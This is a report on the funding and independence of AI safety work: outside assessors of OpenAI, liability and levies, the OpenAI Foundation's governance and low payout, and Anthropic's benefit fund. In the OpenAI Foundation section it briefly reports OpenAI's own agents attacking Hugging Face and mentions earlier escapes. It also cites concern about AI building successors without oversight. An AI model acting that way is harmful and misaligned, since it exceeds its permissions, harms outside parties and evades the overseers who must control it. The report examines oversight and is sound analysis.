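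| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

Outside funding gives the nonprofit Transluce some independence from OpenAI, which it is assessing. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can therefore criticise OpenAI without risking its staff's salaries, and it controls what its report says. But OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, decides whether they get more access and can request redactions of confidential information. They will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and they can't publish any results about it. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

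Some terms protect the assessors. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that merely makes the company look bad. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential to the deal. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

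Critics say this falls far short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

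The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The new terms are still an improvement, because although OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, it used to control that testing more tightly. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). The November agreements also let outsiders see records from training, when a model may pick up bad behaviour long before its release.

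OpenAI still has a large influence on what the assessors look for. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. That delay is sensible when a report describes a security flaw. Goodfire's role is harder to call independent, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment closely resembles contract work.

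Outsiders can test a model without permission if its developer has released its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, in which neither company was involved. Outsiders can't test a model this way if OpenAI keeps it for its own use.

GSK gave up little profit by licensing the tuberculosis vaccine M72, which made it easier for the Gates Foundation to take over its development. OpenAI's best models are among its most valuable assets, so no donor can expect to take one over and test it freely. Low profits keep companies out of neglected diseases but also make them willing to share. AI safety has the opposite problem, because high potential profits draw companies in but make them reluctant to share their models, and a bigger grant to Transluce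 would not change that.

### Making companies pay by law

The law could make AI companies pay for more safety work, because they have valuable sales to protect. A similar law would not have worked for sleeping sickness, since drug companies could have chosen not to develop drugs for the disease.

Liability would make companies compensate the people they harm. A company that expects to pay for a $1 billion accident has a good reason to spend $10 million preventing it. But a court can't take more than a company has. In the example of the $10 trillion disaster, the precaution was worth only $50 million to the shareholders, even though they stood to lose everything. Liability therefore works better for ordinary accidents than for the disasters that most worry many safety researchers.

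Compulsory insurance would help a little, because insurers could require tests before selling a policy. The United States has required nuclear power companies to carry insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, and the companies now share the cost of a large accident. The law also caps their liability, because insurers would not cover an unlimited loss.

Liability has other weaknesses. It may be hard to prove which model contributed to a cyberattack, or to divide the blame between its developer and the criminal who used it. Cases can take years. Fear of lawsuits might also make companies less willing to let in outside assessors, whose reports could become evidence against them.

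Regulation can make companies pay for safety before anybody gets hurt. Drug companies have to pay for trials before they can sell a medicine, and since 1992 they have paid the US Food and Drug Administration fees that help fund its reviews. A similar levy on AI companies could pay for testers whom a public body chooses. A 2% levy on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion would have raised $90 million, about the same as the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. A levy would deal with the conflict of interest in company-funded tests, but the law would also have to give the testers access to the AI systems.

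Opponents can reasonably answer that AI changes faster than regulators can write tests, and that companies may learn to pass an outdated test without becoming safer. Fixed costs are also harder for small companies to bear, and a strict country may lose business to a lax one. Critics of the drug fees add that an agency may become too friendly to the companies that pay for it. These are good reasons to update the tests often and charge small companies less, but solving the problem of lax countries requires an international agreement.

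Donors can influence such laws without paying for everything the laws require. METR, which relies on donations, recently assessed how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about AI systems building more powerful successors without human help, and that some people in the field are calling for rules against this.

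## The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund beside older foundations that owned companies

Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 came from a fortune made at Facebook. Much larger sums are now held as shares in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and Anthropic plans to set aside 5% of its shares for the public benefit. Wellcome, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation each got its wealth from a single company too, and they handled that in very different ways.

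### A charity that appoints a company's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit business in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to balance a stated public purpose against profit, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the foundation controls the company, and the two share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

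The OpenAI Foundation came out of the restructuring with about 26% of the company, plus rights to more shares. In its first tax filing since then, it valued the 26% at $140.2 billion and the rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, or $167 billion in all. It had started 2025 with about $14 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the New York Times report on the filing as ranking the foundation above Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

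The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the company's restructuring, reviews each of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained before allowing it. Only the foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also dismiss them, though Not For Private Gain noted in an earlier update that others can too. When the directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model.

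The committee may matter more for AI safety than any grant the foundation makes, because it can keep a dangerous model off the market rather than only report the danger, as an outside researcher would have to. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at a trial in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not resisted.

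The committee's independence remains doubtful. Its members work part-time, and there is no public sign that they have staff of their own. By September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements with the attorneys general gave OpenAI until late October to name a second such director. Over the summer, it had instead added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a notable OpenAI customer.

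The committee also has a lot to oversee. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and found out only after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to publish what the committee knew about earlier escapes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", although the nonprofit can veto a product.

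### One billion dollars out of $167 billion

The foundation still gives little relative to its wealth. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $7.5 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. The 2025 grants went to more than 200 organisations, mostly for civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in disease research, jobs, community programmes and what it calls AI resilience. Part of that would count towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, for which the foundation has given no timetable.

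It appears to be ahead of the one-year plan. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same New York Times report. Set against its assets at the end of 2025, the plan gives

payout rate = $1 billion / $167 billion ≈ 0.6%.

At the 5% rate that American private foundations must meet, the foundation would spend about $8.4 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, it would need more than 25 years to fulfil the $25 billion commitment, because some of that money goes to other programmes.

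AI model safety is one of four areas within the resilience programme, alongside cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and defences against engineered pandemics. The foundation has not published a separate figure for it. A few months after the programme started, Zaremba reported that more than $130 million of resilience grants were nearly final. Model safety will not receive all of that money, and even the full amount would be less than the $160 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Resolution alone.

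The low payout has some fair excuses. Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet listed on a stock exchange. The foundation had only $14 million at the start of 2025, so most of what it has paid out since must have come from selling shares or from new money. It made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive by September.

Waiting has also been profitable so far. Not For Private Gain put the stake at close to $200 billion in September, so it had gained roughly $33 billion in nine months, more than thirty times the planned grants. A charity that expected such growth to continue could help more people by giving later, but that argument is much weaker for safety research than for an endowed professorship. Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is even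 roughly right, a safety grant made in 2035 will come too late to influence how people build the systems that matter most.

AI safety could not absorb $8.4 billion a year now, because that is several times what companies, donors and governments seem to spend on it together. But the foundation's other main cause is disease research, and medicine could absorb that much, since the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends more than five times that sum every year. A shortage of good projects therefore can't explain why the foundation's total is so low.

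### Why the 5% rule does not apply

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so the 1969 rules on minimum payouts and owning businesses, which cover only private foundations, don't apply to it. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill, explains why it still qualifies as a public charity after the restructuring, though some commentators had doubted that it did.

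A charity usually earns public charity status by showing that enough of its support over five years came from the public or the government. The normal threshold is a third, though a tenth can be enough if the charity meets other conditions. Neither a rise in the value of its shares nor the profit from selling them counts as support, so a charity can gain $167 billion of stock and still pass. Dividends do count toward total support, as investment income, so large dividends from OpenAI could make the test harder for the foundation to meet.

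If it became a private foundation, it would have to pay out $8.4 billion a year, and it would probably have to give up part of its hold on the company to stay within the 20% limit on voting shares. It would also owe tax on its investment income, including gains on any shares it sold.

State law still applies to the foundation. California's rules on charitable funds require a charity to diversify its investments unless special circumstances mean its purposes are better served without diversification. The foundation could make only a weak argument that it needs the stake to control the company, because under the published terms its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares and doesn't seem to depend on how much of the company it owns. The attorneys general could have required a minimum payout as one of their 20 concessions but did not.

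### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic has promised a smaller share of a more valuable company. In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, the company committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a set baseline.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that price, 5% is worth $75 billion. If the baseline were also $1.5 trillion, the company then grew by 50% to $2.25 trillion, and the board added the 2%, the fund would own 7% of the company. That stake would be worth about $158 billion, more than double the original $75 billion.

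The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. Its main example is help for workers who lose out to AI. An ordinary company of this type doesn't have to pay out a set amount, limit its business with insiders or publish a yearly tax return as a charity does. It can invest, lend or give, and can stop doing any of these.

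The announcement does not commit the fund to AI safety. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the company because it says the work has commercial as well as public value, and it plans to use the fund for things the company would not do. That division fits the argument that customers pay for reliable AI products, but it is unclear who will pay for safety research that has no commercial value or that might embarrass Anthropic.

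The seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their equity are a more likely source of such money. Anthropic has also matched its employees' donations of shares, and about half the staff take part. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, by the Axios reporter Bradley Olson (2026), reports that the company gave three shares for each one an early employee donated, so a donation of $1 million of stock would have sent $4 million to charity in total.

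The founders' pledges, the matched donations and the fund together cover about 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That is $300 billion at the listing price. About $225 billion of it would come from the pledges and matched donations, and that part alone is bigger than the OpenAI Foundation.

Nobody knows how much of the pledged money will go to AI safety. The pledges name no cause, and donors may reasonably prefer another one, such as fighting malaria. Several founders and employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where donations do the most good and that has supported AI safety for years. Jared Kaplan recalls that when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes deserved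 money.

### Which promises are binding

| Promise | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release | Part of the agreements with two attorneys general |
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion for disease research and AI resilience | Public commitment without a timetable |
| OpenAI Foundation: at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026 | A stated expectation, already met in approved grants |
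| Anthropic: 5% of shares for the fund | Conditional on stockholders' approval when announced |
| Anthropic: a further 2% for each step in value | At the board's discretion |
| Anthropic: no lobbying or political giving with the fund's shares | The company's own rule |
| Anthropic's founders: 80% of their equity | Personal pledges |

OpenAI's firm promises are mostly about control, and both companies' promises about spending are much less firm. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing away next year, it would break no payout rule, although an attorney general could ask whether it was serving its mission. A wealthy person's public pledge is normally a statement of intent that no court will enforce. But an employee who has already transferred shares to a charity can't take them back.

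Anthropic's fund depends on the people who run Anthropic. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The trust could in principle choose directors who would add the extra 2% when the time came. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the fund can't rely on the trust's support unless they support it too.

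The ban on lobbying and political giving stops Anthropic from using the fund's shares to buy influence with legislators. It also prevents those shares from funding lobbying for stricter AI laws, including laws Anthropic might dislike.

### Control, diversification and payout

The table sets the new funds beside the older ones, with Wellcome and HHMI shown before and after they sold their companies.

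| Funder | Control | Assets in its own company | Yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome, early 1980s | Owned the whole company | Nearly all | Depended on dividends |
| Wellcome, 2024/25 | No controlled drug company | Spread across many investments | 5.4% |
| HHMI, 1983 | Owned all of Hughes Aircraft | Nearly all | About 1.1% of the price two years later |
| HHMI, 2024/25 | No controlled company | Spread across many investments | 3.8% |
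| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | Most of the votes with about 28% of the shares | About two-thirds, counting Novonesis | 1.1% |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Appoints the company's board, but shares nearly all its directors | Nearly all | About 0.6% planned |
| Anthropic's fund | Belongs to the company | Anthropic shares | No published target |

In formal structure, the OpenAI Foundation most resembles the Novo Nordisk Foundation, an enterprise foundation that also controls its company with roughly a quarter of the shares. Critics quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reject the comparison because the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants. They are right about the grants, but the boards now differ less than they suggest, since the Danish foundation's chair also chairs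 Novo Nordisk. He does call this temporary, while overlap is the normal arrangement at OpenAI.

The Danish foundation also receives dividends, which let it give away billions of kroner a year without selling its core shares. AI companies are spending their money on computing, and Anthropic plans no dividends, so the new funds will have to sell shares or find cash elsewhere to make large grants.

The OpenAI Foundation could sell shares and lose little control over the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation would lose its majority of votes if it sold too many of its high-vote shares, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints directors through Class N shares, which are separate from the shares that hold its wealth. If it sold 5% of its remaining stake every year and the company issued no new shares, it would own 26% × 0.95^10, or about 16%, after ten years, and its power to appoint directors would not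 change.

More than 60 organisations in a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI want the foundation to diversify in case AI shares crash. Taylor replies that the foundation's stake will be worth more "the more OpenAI succeeds as a company", giving it more to spend. The older cases support both sides. Wellcome sold its drug company in stages and grew rich on other investments. The Novo Nordisk Foundation kept its company and became even richer, but that stake then lost 45% of its value in a year. A foundation could combine the two approaches by selling a modest amount each year, provided it could find buyers. That will be easier once OpenAI lists, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner.

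HHMI's history is the least flattering comparison. It spent very little on science while Hughes controlled it. Independent trustees later sold the company, and by 1988 HHMI's budget was about four times its 1983 spending. Some of that increase came from the tax settlement, but the trustees could not have spent the money if it had stayed in an unlisted defence contractor.

When nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies in the 1990s, they first had to set aside their charitable assets permanently. The deals produced separate institutions with their own boards, such as the California Endowment. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's foundation and company were by contrast tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

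With a clean separation like that, an independent foundation with no special rights over OpenAI could not have stopped the release of a dangerous model. The overlapping boards are still hard to defend, because a foundation can have a veto over a company without sharing its directors. The attorneys general seem to have partly accepted this when they asked for a second director who would serve only the foundation.

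### Paying for research on one's own product

Wellcome, HHMI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation all had conflicts of interest, but none was founded to study the dangers of its own company's product. Hughes Aircraft made radar and missiles, which were unrelated to the genetics HHMI supported. Wellcome and Novo funded medical research in fields where their companies sold drugs, and critics worried that grateful doctors would prescribe those drugs. Still, government regulators judged whether the drugs were safe, using trials the companies had to pay for.

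An OpenAI Foundation grant for AI model safety may fund research into whether OpenAI's models deceive people. If the findings are bad enough, customers and investors may leave. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, more than it plans to give away in a year. The directors responsible for the foundation's money also have a duty to the company, except on safety and security decisions, where the mission comes first.

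Zaremba, who runs these grants, co-founded OpenAI. A researcher who wants a second grant therefore has a reason to choose a question that won't embarrass Zaremba or his former colleagues, even if the foundation never asks for this.

OpenAI's conduct towards its critics has been mixed. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal messages about their organising and funding. Some of them saw this as intimidation. But OpenAI's foundation also gave $450,000 to PICO California, a network of community groups in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. The grant came with no unusual limits on advocacy, and PICO's director said the network would keep pressing the foundation. One grant to a critic of OpenAI's corporate structure is encouraging, but funding someone who finds a fault in the company's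 best-selling model would be a harder test.

Not For Private Gain also warns that the foundation could pay for things the company should buy itself. In June 2026 the foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have contributed as companies. If the foundation pays a bill that OpenAI would otherwise have paid, its money benefits OpenAI's other shareholders, who own about three-quarters of the company.

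Industries have paid for research on their own dangers before. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a committee that promised objective research on smoking and health, but for decades it supported work that drew attention away from cigarettes. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which has studied pollution from vehicles since 1980, is a better example. Car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency fund it, but its own scientific committees choose and review the studies. The OpenAI Foundation could deliberately give up some control over research in the same way, by giving a fixed sum for several years to a body whose members it did not select.

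### Whether scrutiny of AI depends on AI share prices

Stan argues that scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on how investors value AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His estimate assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and he presents it as a projection rather than a pledge. If a twentieth of the $40 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient was on course to commit in 2026.

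A fall in share prices would not necessarily ruin the field, because the new fortunes are so large compared with it. If the OpenAI Foundation lost 80% of its assets, it would have about $33 billion left, and 5% of that is $1.7 billion, still more than the foundation plans to give to all its causes this year. A crash would do more harm to groups that had hired staff because of promises from individual employees whose wealth was all in one company. Donors can reduce this danger by selling shares before they promise grants, or by basing grants on average share prices over several years, much as the Novo Nordisk Foundation does with its spending.

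Owning AI shares has an advantage for a donor who cares about AI risk. The shares should do best if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research is likely to need the most money. Some philanthropists call this mission hedging. The hedge would fail if one company's system caused a disaster, because investors would sell AI shares just as the need for outside investigators became urgent.

The more serious concern is what the funders choose to examine. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient, also invested in that round. Good Ventures, his foundation with Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants that Coefficient recommends. Moskovitz has reportedly since moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, beyond his personal use.

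Holding the stake for charity addresses the suspicion that Moskovitz funds AI safety to enrich himself, but it doesn't make the grants neutral between companies. If Anthropic's shares rise, the couple have more to give to AI safety and their other causes. Out of concern for those other causes, a well-meaning grant-maker could then be reluctant to fund work that hurts Anthropic, and outsiders would find this motive harder to spot than personal greed.

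This also makes Redwood Research's role in the Hugging Face investigation weaker evidence that the money comes without conditions. Redwood, a Coefficient grantee, examined a serious failure at OpenAI, but OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and an Anthropic shareholder has little to lose from bad news about it. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, since METR also relies on donations and its findings worried people in the field.

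The funders mainly reply that commercial success pays for public benefit. Taylor says this of OpenAI, and Anthropic says much the same of its fund, which is designed to own a larger share of the company as the company grows. They are probably right about the amount of money. But the reply does not address whether researchers can publish results that damage the company and still expect another grant. To make that possible, the donors would need to give up either the shares or the choice of projects.

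Anthropic's employees may do better here than the company's fund because there are so many of them. A researcher whom one employee turns down can try another, whereas the fund has a single owner, so a researcher it rejected would have nobody else there to ask. Some employees also took their jobs because they were worried about AI. But they all hold shares in the same company, and many of them know each other.
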